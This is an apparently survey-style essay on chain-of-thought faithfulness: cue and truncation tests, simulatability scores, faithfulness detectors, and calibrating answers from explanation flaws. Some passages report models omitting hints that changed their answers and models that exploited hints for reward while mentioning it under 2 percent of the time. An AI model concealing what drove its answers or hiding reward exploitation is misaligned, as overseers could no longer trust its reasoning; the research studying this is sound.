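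The test is useful because it can identify a cause of the model's answer. The model gave one answer without the hint and another with it, so in most cases the hint probably made the difference, though a model that wavers between options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. If the chain of thought omits the hint, it leaves out something that mattered. If it mentions the hint, it may still leave out other causes, which the test doesn't check.

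Researchers still disagree about how serious an omission is. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that the cue test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since any short text must leave out most of a computation spread over billions of weights. They applied other measures of faithfulness to chains that had failed the cue test. One of these replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. In some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the cue test were faithful by another measure. Letting models generate more text also raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint, to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

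This shows that the chains had some effect on the answers, but not that they were faithful. A chain can lead the model to the hinted answer through invented arithmetic. Removing that chain would change the answer, even though reading it doesn't reveal the hint. Barez and colleagues describe such a case, a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", for which the model wrote a multi-step derivation that used a spurious step to reach 4. An account can reasonably leave out one minor influence among many for brevity, but it is much harder to justify leaving out the one change that reversed the answer.

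*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises the separate objection that cue tests work only when cues fool models, so they leave fewer cases to score as models improve. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". However, in Young's tests, hints still changed answers in 20 to 45 percent of runs on average, depending on the model.

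### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

The other kind of intervention changes the reasoning but not the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and applied them to a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

The simplest test is to cut the chain of thought short. The researchers removed everything after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with the full chain, it had probably computed that answer before writing anything.

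In the second test, another model inserts a mistake into the chain and the original model continues from there. One problem states that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2 percent, which is one of the options. The inserted mistake changed 24 percent to 20 percent. The model then calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent, so its answer to this question depended on what the chain contained.

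Dependence on the chain varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer without one more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10 percent of the time. The model answered 96 percent of the easiest science questions correctly with or without a chain, so it had little need of one. However, dependence did not track how much the chain helped. On a set of logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

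The other two tests check whether a chain might help in hidden ways. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave the model the same amount of text to compute over, but did not improve accuracy over having no chain. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. These results are from 2023 and used chains that averaged four sentences, so they may not hold for the much longer chains of reasoning models.

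If the answer stays the same wherever the chain of thought is cut short, the chain may be a rationalisation, or it may correctly describe steps that the model could also carry out internally. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even if it was written after the conclusion was inevitable. They chose each test to rule out a particular failure, and did not treat a pass as proof of faithfulness.

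If the answer changes when the written reasoning is altered, the text has an effect, but this doesn't show that the effect runs through the steps as a reader understands them. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have obtained 13 in some way that the chain does not record.

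*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a detector based only on responses to a set of interventions cannot distinguish a mechanism that uses its stated reasoning from one that does not if both would respond identically. More varied interventions make identical responses less likely but cannot rule them out.

### Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

Simulatability avoids asking what an explanation left out. It measures what a reader can do with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the idea to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The reader is a second model, the predictor, which sees how the model under study (the reference model) answered one question and predicts its answer to a similar one. The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

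NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Acc_with and Acc_without are the predictor's accuracies with and without the explanation. The denominator is the largest possible improvement, so the score is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if accuracy doesn't change, and negative if accuracy falls. For Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.18 percent of the time without explanations and 81.44 percent with them. The gain is 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, so the NSG is 35.6 percent, meaning the explanations reduced errors by a little over a third.

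The related questions came from seven datasets. Most contain real records of patients, employees, bank customers or people in a census, and the model has to make a yes/no prediction about each person. One consists of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In the datasets of records, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. This keeps the changed inputs realistic, which Ye and colleagues had also required in their tests of attributions. There were 1,000 pairs from each dataset, and the results below are averages over five predictors. The last column shows how often an explanation was "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it.

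| Reference model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
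| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B had the highest score, 36.5 percent. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference. In the Qwen family, the short explanations written for users were more useful to predictors than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long. Scores fall short of perfect partly because of randomness in the reference model's own answers. Even a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8 percent.

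NSG varied widely between subjects. Across models, it was 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes and 6 percent for the vehicle dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent, so readers would have predicted its choices better by ignoring what it wrote. GPT-5.2's answers show how an explanation can lead to wrong predictions. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight and cited a principle against taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, contradicting that principle.

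Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. Without an explanation, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4 percent of the cases where the reference model had kept its answer. Explanations cut this to 18.2 percent. Stronger predictors made fewer such errors without explanations and gained only about 5 points of accuracy from them, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker predictors. An explanation can therefore help a weak predictor by making it predict fewer changes, whether or not the explanation describes the model's actual criteria.

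### Whether models know something about themselves

To test whether any plausible explanation would have done as well, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. In all five families, a model's own explanations were more useful than the replacements. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. The smallest difference, 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3, is still informative because the Gemma models do not write a chain of thought first, so their advantage cannot come from rereading one.

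One example shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the person had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

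This is evidence against Sarkar's strongest claim, that a model's explanation cannot reflect how the model reached its answer because the model has no access to that information. If explanations were only generic text that looks like a justification, it shouldn't matter which model wrote them, except that a stronger model should write better ones.

However, this advantage makes up only about 5 to 12 percent of the total gain, and borrowed explanations provide the rest. Some of that remainder may be real information, since two models that agree on an answer may also use similar criteria. Still, most of the gain could have come from an observer with no access to the model's internals.

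It is also unclear whether the advantage requires anything like introspection. Sarkar is right that an explanation is another run of the model, but the same weights produce both the explanation and the prediction. If those weights link short service to leaving, the link may affect both what the model predicts and what it writes about why people leave. The explanation would then match the prediction without being derived from it. Such an explanation helps to predict behaviour, but it would fail in cases like the addition of 36 and 59, where what a model has learned to write about a task differs from how it performs the task.

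### When the predictor is a person

Most of the evidence for simulatability comes from models reading other models' explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people as well as model judges, using StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that need some unstated knowledge. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

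People's accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or by about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence that they understood the model rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The result depended on how the researchers had changed the question. Explanations helped most, by 6 points, when the new version spelled out a relevant fact. On average, they didn't help when another language model had written the new version. The participants' notes suggest that an explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. One about free school lunches, for example, named the programme that provides them and stated who is eligible. An explanation was little use when the new question changed a condition it hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct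 guess.

Model judges gained far more than people did, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Whether GPT-4 and the other models had written the explanation before or after the answer made little difference. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the model judges could apparently decline to guess. Before it saw any explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time on one set of yes/no questions, which is worse than chance, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often. Predictors that always had to answer improved by 5 to 12 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

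On the questions that people also answered, the judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60 percent of the time. A high NSG with model predictors is therefore weak evidence that a human reader would understand the model better. Hong and Roth claim only that the explanations can be useful, not that they are faithful.

### Do the two kinds of evidence conflict?

Cue tests suggest that models often leave out what changed their answers, while simulatability tests suggest that their explanations are informative. Both can be true of the same explanation. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from a patient's age and type of chest pain, but is also influenced by a doctor's opinion in the prompt. Its explanation mentions only age and pain. An observer predicts the model's diagnoses for 100 similar patients, with the doctor's opinion unchanged, and gets 70 right without the explanation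 and 88 right with it. The NSG is (88 − 70) / (100 − 70), or 60 percent, which is higher than any model's score in the table. The observer then predicts the diagnoses for 100 prompts in which only the doctor's opinion differs. The explanation gives no reason to expect the diagnosis to change, so the observer misses every change.

The scores differ because the related inputs differ. An NSG reflects only the features that vary across the chosen inputs, so omitting a cause that stays constant doesn't lower the score. The definition lets researchers choose the inputs, so someone who suspects that a model defers to authority can include prompts with and without an expert's opinion. The score will then fall if the explanation omits the opinion's effect. An advantage over counting mentions is that no judge has to decide whether a passing reference to a professor is an acknowledgement.

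There is some evidence that scores fall on more sensitive subjects. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the measure to questions designed to reveal social stereotypes and found an NSG of 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. However, it found no sign that models were concealing the use of race, sex or age when predicting incomes. Changing those features did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing a person's education did. The models seemed to have more trouble describing complicated criteria than disclosing embarrassing ones. The paper covers only settings where a model has nothing to gain from misreporting, and it leaves open whether the results would carry over to a model that does. Young reports a finding by Chen and colleagues that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so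 less than 2 percent of the time.

The argument against calling a chain of thought an explanation is based on such situations. Barez and colleagues say a chain of thought explains an answer only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. They describe a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a stationary sign, while its chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would try to fix the wrong fault. An average improvement in prediction would not help them much, because they need to understand this particular failure. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine.

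Barez and colleagues' first condition is too strict for interpretation, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad steps. Their other two conditions suit that goal better, and they do not insist on a complete record of the computation. They also want people to keep using chains of thought to communicate and check ideas, as long as no one treats the chains as sufficient evidence of how the model works.

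The two camps hold similar views. Noah Siegel is an author of both papers, and the more optimistic one acknowledges that its measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The evidence supports using a model's account to form hypotheses about what it will do, which further runs can test, but it does not support relying on an untested account, particularly when the answer may depend on something the model has a reason to leave out.

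### Telling whether one explanation is faithful

A reader usually has a single chain of thought and wants to know whether to believe it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for deciding this. It contains over 1,000 chains by four models on logic, general facts, algebra and biology. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 790 correct answers in the main count, 185 (nearly a quarter) came with unfaithful reasoning. Of the 393 wrong answers, 189 (nearly half) came with faithful reasoning.

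These labels may be wrong because nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning. The annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided arguments, so they would miss an invented account that was fluent and logically complete. If a model reached "Mary" by miscounting names and then wrote that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, the explanation would probably pass. High agreement between the annotators shows only that they applied the same criteria, which may not detect unfaithfulness.

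Shen and colleagues scored eleven methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains the method flagged. The figures below are averages over the four subjects.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Cutting the chain short | 50.7 | 40.1 | 27.1 | 45.9 |
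| Adding a mistake | 56.7 | 47.5 | 35.1 | 40.1 |
| A model judging the whole chain | 73.6 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 47.4 |

The test that adds mistakes did best in algebra, where each step depends on the one before. It scored 66.7 on Llama's algebra chains but only 15.4 on GPT-4o-mini's biology chains, where changing a minor step often doesn't change the answer. The model judge did best overall, but it had an advantage because it read the same text as the annotators and looked for similar signs. Shen and colleagues suggest that its lower scores on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini may mean that stronger models write more convincing false accounts. But those models also produced fewer unfaithful chains, which lowers F1 even for random guessing.

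Later work is less favourable to model judges. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, where chance is 0.5. On Qwen 3's chains, a model judge scored 0.673 in algebra, 0.571 on general facts and 0.444 in biology. The paper's own method translates the model's internal values into words at each layer and tracks how they change along the chain. It averaged 0.749 on Qwen 3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1 over five datasets, about 9 points above the best alternative for each model. This suggests that the internal values contain information about faithfulness that the text does not. However, the method learns from labelled chains, so on FaithCoT-Bench it inherits the annotators' oversights.

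Detectors are also unstable. Mohammad and colleagues tested six types of detector on nearly 15,000 chains and found that all six became much less accurate on new subjects, models or languages. Random variation between runs caused over 80 percent of the inconsistency in verdicts, although they had expected such shifts to cause most of it. Combining four runs of a detector removed most of the inconsistency and did almost as well as a new method they designed to be stable. A single verdict on a chain is therefore weak evidence, even from a detector with a good average score.

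## Estimating whether an answer is right from its explanation

Explanations that often contain errors can still help a verifier, provided the errors occur mainly when the answer is wrong. For example, if a model misstates facts mostly in support of wrong answers, a reader who spots a misstatement can discard the answer without knowing how the model reached it. This works as long as flaws in explanations correlate with errors in answers, even if the explanations aren't faithful. That is useful because faithfulness is hard to establish for a single chain of thought.

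Even an imperfect correlation is useful if the system is allowed to decline some questions. In selective prediction, the system ranks its answers by a confidence score, gives the highest-ranked ones and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the coverage-accuracy curve plots accuracy on those questions against coverage.

Suppose a model answers four questions and gets three right. If the wrong answer ranks third, accuracy is 100 percent at coverages of 25 and 50 percent, 67 percent at a coverage of 75 percent, and 75 percent at full coverage. The average of these four accuracies, about 85, approximates the area under the curve. The area would be 94 if the wrong answer ranked last and 48 if it ranked first. No ranking can reach 100 if any answer is wrong, so comparing rankings by area is fair only when they rank the same answers.

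The simplest score is the probability that the model gives its own answer. A calibrator is an attempt to do better.

### A calibrator built on attributions

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, started from a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. They assumed that users could run the model but not change its weights. The model had an F1 score of 92.2 on SQuAD and 68.0 on adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the passages. F1 here gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer.

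A person who saw that the model had ignored the names in a question might distrust its answer. The calibrator learns rules like this from data.

1. Run LIME to get a score φᵢ for each word.
2. Label each word by its location (question, passage or answer), and by its location combined with its part of speech, such as "proper noun in the question".
3. For each label, add up the scores of the words that have it.
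4. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines several hundred decision trees, to predict from these sums whether the model's answer is right. The training data are 500 questions from the new dataset.

The sum for a label v is

F(v, x, φ) = Σᵢ 1[word i has label v] · φᵢ

If a question contains two proper nouns with attribution scores of 0.3 and 0.2, the feature for proper nouns in the question is their sum, 0.5. The forest gets 78 of these features and 85 others, including the model's five highest answer probabilities, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and features for the same word labels without attribution scores. Comparing this forest with one trained on the 85 alone shows how much the explanations add. The table gives areas under the coverage-F1 curve, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

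| Basis of the ranking | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Forest without explanations | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Forest with SHAP scores | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Forest with LIME scores | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

On adversarial SQuAD, the explanations added 6.5 points. When the system answered only the top quarter of questions, its F1 was 92.3, about what the model scored on ordinary SQuAD. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions were not designed to fool the model, the explanations added only 1 to 2 points.

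The calibrator's most important feature on adversarial SQuAD was the attribution to proper nouns in the question. The dataset's misleading sentences closely resemble the question but typically name the wrong person or place, so a model that relies on the names is harder to fool. This feature therefore helps detect the one weakness that the dataset was built to exploit. Models have no single weakness of this kind on more natural questions, which probably explains the smaller gains there.

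The method also takes a lot of computation, about 2,048 model runs per question. On adversarial SQuAD, further training on the same 500 questions worked better, with an area of 92.7, but it requires access to the model's weights. On TriviaQA, the calibrator did slightly better than further training, 78.7 to 77.6.

### How often a false explanation means a wrong answer

A year later Ye and Durrett turned to explanations in words. They tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, on 250 questions about the artificial passages on students and plumbers, where a program can check whether an explanation is factual. When the model answered before explaining, 54.8 percent of its answers were right and 51.6 percent of its explanations were factual. In 89.6 percent of cases, either the answer was right and the explanation was factual, or the answer was wrong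 and the explanation was not factual.

Those three percentages determine the full breakdown. There were 137 right answers, 129 factual explanations and 26 disagreements between the two. Because right answers outnumbered factual explanations by 8, the disagreements must be 17 right answers with non-factual explanations and 9 wrong answers with factual ones.

| | Factual | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|
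| Right answer | 120 | 17 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | 104 |

Answers with factual explanations were right 93 percent of the time (120 of 129), and answers with non-factual explanations were right 14 percent of the time (17 of 121).

Logic partly explains this pattern. True statements can't imply a wrong answer, so an explanation for a wrong answer must either contain a false statement or fail to support the answer. In the predict-then-explain order, 95.2 percent of InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers, so nearly every wrong answer required a false statement. For example, once a model has wrongly answered that Tiffany calls a governor, it can justify this only by saying that the musician she calls is a governor.

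The same calculation for the explain-then-predict order gives much weaker figures, roughly 67 and 35 percent. Only 64.8 percent of those explanations were consistent, and true statements are poor evidence for an answer that doesn't follow from them. The results for the other models fit this account. The last two columns of the table below are calculated the same way from the published percentages. OPT is Meta's model, and text-davinci-002 is a later OpenAI model.

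| Model | Order | Consistent (%) | Right if factual (%) | Right if non-factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | predict-then-explain | 96 | 97 | 7 |
| InstructGPT | predict-then-explain | 95 | 93 | 14 |
| text-davinci-002 | explain-then-predict | 85 | 92 | 19 |
| GPT-3 | predict-then-explain | 83 | 79 | 23 |
| OPT | predict-then-explain | 81 | 57 | 9 |
| InstructGPT | explain-then-predict | 65 | 67 | 35 |
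| GPT-3 | explain-then-predict | 65 | 61 | 25 |
| OPT | explain-then-predict | 47 | 34 | 16 |

The more consistent a model's explanations are, the better their factuality indicates whether its answers are right. For all four models, factuality separated right from wrong answers better when the explanation came after the answer and so could not have influenced it. An explanation can evidently indicate whether an answer is right even if the answer does not depend on it.

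This advantage did not carry over to adversarial HotpotQA, where Ye and Durrett judged InstructGPT's explanations by hand. The figures there work out to 76 and 6 percent for explain-then-predict and 73 and 12 percent for predict-then-explain. Many wrong answers in this set had factual explanations. In one case, the model correctly gave the birth years of George Atzerodt (1835) and Andrew Johnson (1808), then concluded that Atzerodt was older.

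### A calibrator built on free text

On the artificial passages, the check can directly improve the answers. Each explanation consists of two statements and is factual only if both exactly match sentences in the passage. From InstructGPT's five most likely answers, Ye and Durrett chose the most likely one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4 percent (slightly lower than in the count above) to 74.8 percent.

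Real explanations paraphrase, so exact matching fails. For adversarial HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett used word overlap as a substitute. The score of one explanation sentence E⁽ⁱ⁾ is the largest share of its words that appear together in any one paragraph P, and the whole explanation gets the score of its worst sentence:

V(E⁽ⁱ⁾) = max over P of |E⁽ⁱ⁾ ∩ P| / |E⁽ⁱ⁾|, and V(E) = minᵢ V(E⁽ⁱ⁾)

According to one passage, the chapters of the manga *Seito Shokun!* fill 24 volumes, while a decoy paragraph gives 64 for another title. InstructGPT wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters. Three of those five words ("Seito", "Shokun" and "chapters") occur in the right paragraph, so the overlap score is 0.6. With "24" in place of "64", it would be 0.8. The difference is small, and overlap can miss an error entirely. Every word of the false statement "Nicholas is a governor" appears in the passage about governors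 and musicians, so the statement would score a perfect 1 if that passage counted as one paragraph. Ye and Durrett call the overlap a weak signal.

The calibrator then combines this score, v, with the model's probabilities, p:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here [p; v] is the list of probabilities with v added at the end, W and b are numbers learned from a few dozen labelled examples, and softmax converts the results into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinary calibration uses the same formula without v, so comparing the two shows what the explanation adds.

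In the E-SNLI dataset, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. InstructGPT's accuracy was 56.8 percent with plain prompts. Prompting for explanations raised it to 59.4 percent, adding ordinary calibration raised it to 65.4 percent, and the full calibrator, trained on 128 labelled examples, raised it to 68.5 percent. The overlap score therefore contributed 3.1 points of the 11.7-point gain. With only 32 labelled examples, it added nothing.

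Explanations on E-SNLI often appeal to common sense, so their overlap with the given sentence doesn't really measure whether they are true. The overlap still helped the calibrator, because a calibrator can use a feature that correlates with right answers even if nobody is sure what the feature measures.

For selective prediction on adversarial HotpotQA, the area under the coverage-accuracy curve rose from 64.4 with the model's own confidence to 66.0 with 32 labelled examples and 68.8 with 64. Results varied by about 3 points between training sets, so the gain with 32 examples could be noise. When the explanation came after the answer, the area rose from 58.4 to 62.6.

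### Finding the flaws in current models' reasoning

For reasoning models, the counterpart of a non-factual explanation is a chain of thought with a false step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists annotated 174 of them, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements.

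| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

Every solution without a false step had a right answer, compared with 22 percent of solutions with a false step. The correlation between correct steps and right answers is at least as strong as in 2022. It may look somewhat stronger than it is, because the annotators had the reference answers and could have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

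Of the 24 right answers whose explanations contained a false step, only two depended on an invalid argument. In the other 22, the model corrected the error, made it in a line of reasoning it later abandoned or in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the conclusion. A verifier who could tell these errors from ones the answer depends on would reject few right answers.

The false steps are hard to find. Eight language models read the solutions without the reference answer and judged whether each contained an error. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525, barely above chance, to 0.844. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, caught 73 percent of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. Its published rates imply that roughly 91 percent of the solutions it passed had right answers, compared with about 16 percent of those it flagged. A perfect factuality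 check achieved similar results on InstructGPT's two-sentence explanations, but for far easier questions.

However, a capable reader might be solving the problem itself and ignoring the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues tested how a belief about the answer affects the reading by telling seven of the readers that wrong answers were certified correct. The readers flagged the same solutions 39 percentage points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 98 of 177 cases where a reader had earlier pinpointed the first false step, it now passed the solution. A reader that independently makes the same mistake as the model may overlook flaws in the same way.

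*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests more directly what the reasoning adds. Model judges assessed answers with and without the chain of thought behind them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2 percent right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

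| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) | Right answers accepted, answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |

The reasoning led the weak judge to accept nearly every answer. DeepSeek and Claude had the two strongest results, and Claude's overall agreement with the truth rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent. But Claude also began to reject almost half of the right answers. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge can raise its overall agreement just by rejecting more answers, right or wrong. If right and wrong answers count equally, Claude's accuracy fell from about 81 to 74 percent, and only DeepSeek's rose, by less than 3 points.

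The trade might still be worthwhile for selective prediction. The answers Claude accepted were right 49 percent of the time without the reasoning and 69 percent with it, while coverage fell from 43 to 19 percent. Determining whether Claude ranked the answers better or only became stricter would require confidence scores and a full accuracy-coverage curve, not just yes-or-no verdicts.

On easy arithmetic problems, a weak judge can appear to benefit from seeing the reasoning behind an answer even if it doesn't assess that reasoning critically. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in judging answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent when it saw the reasoning. But with the reasoning, it accepted 99 percent of the answers, of which 94 percent were right.

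When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements into the chains, nearly all judges became more likely to reject an answer, and inserting false statements strengthened the effect. The judges were responding to fluency as well as to truth. Every judge accepted more wrong answers after reading chains from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B.

### Signals on the surface of the text

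A calibrator can also ignore an explanation's content and use features that can be counted, such as the length of the chain of thought, which is the simplest. According to *U-Space* (2026), length is a useful signal in aggregate, but the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap too much to determine whether an individual answer is right. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that wrong responses from reasoning models are longer and contain more linguistic markers.

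Neither signal is reliable across tasks. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found the opposite trend for length on a causal reasoning task, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its reasoning chains and 0.58 on the longest quarter. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that hedging words were denser in wrong answers on one task but found no significant difference on another.

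*CoRA* (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts correctness, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). Many results on medical and science questions were near 0.55. Results were better on mathematics, up to 0.741 for a Qwen2.5 model, but only after training designed to align the model's confidence with its reasoning. The same model scored 0.592 after more standard reinforcement learning.

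The structure of the chain seems to contain more information. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, drew each chain as a graph and measured the share of steps on branches that the model later abandoned. Across ten reasoning models, this share predicted correctness better than length or the amount of text spent reviewing earlier steps. Cutting the abandoned branches out of the chains and letting the models continue raised accuracy significantly. The failed branches therefore caused some of the errors, rather than just appearing on harder questions.

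### When the correlation breaks

Length and hedging can accompany wrong answers because hard questions produce all three. A calibrator can use this correlation, but it may not hold when the questions or the model change. For example, the 2021 attribution calibrator was trained on adversarial SQuAD, where it gained 13 points over the model's confidence, but it did worse than that confidence on TriviaQA (72.9 against 76.7) and HotpotQA (71.4 against 75.7). Calibrators trained on those two datasets also failed on adversarial SQuAD, though they transferred between the two with gains of a little over a point.

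Varied training data helped the calibrator. Ye and Durrett trained it on ordinary SQuAD questions mixed with one other dataset, then tested it on SQuAD mixed with a dataset it had not seen. It outperformed the model's confidence in all six pairings. With HotpotQA in training and adversarial SQuAD in the test, the calibrator's area under the curve was 91.7, compared with 85.0 for the model's confidence.

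Current models show similar problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted confidence signals on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on four other benchmarks. A learned combination of six signals gave no improvement on the new benchmarks. One signal reversed in Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. A higher probability for the answer indicated a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

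*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen3-8B model on the past answers of several other models to predict which were right. This model outperformed predictors trained on a single target model and also worked on models absent from its training data. Models had no noticeable advantage in predicting their own correctness, which suggests that much of the relevant information is in the question and the response, and that another model can learn to use it.

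Checks on content have a firmer basis than surface signals, since true premises and valid steps guarantee a right answer on any dataset. But a flawed explanation can accompany a right answer, and the link between flawed explanations and wrong answers can weaken. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model learned to solve arithmetic word problems with reasoning that a program can check. On problems that needed 15 operations, 0.5 percent of its right answers came with invalid reasoning, compared with 31.6 percent on problems that needed 23 operations, which was beyond the range of its training. A verifier who rejected every invalid chain would therefore discard nearly a third of the right answers on the longer problems.

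Training can also remove the link between correct reasoning and correct answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned small models on correct answers paired with incorrect reasoning. The models still answered well, though their reasoning was mostly wrong, so a flaw in the reasoning was no longer evidence that the answer was wrong.

### What faithfulness would add

Faithful explanations would be one reason for the correlation to last. When InstructGPT wrote that Nicholas is a governor, it may have confused two people in the passage, and the false statement would then report the cause of the wrong answer. Or it may have guessed "Tiffany" and then invented support. A verifier can reject the answer either way. But if the model changes, invented support could become true but irrelevant, while faithful explanations would still expose the model's confusions.

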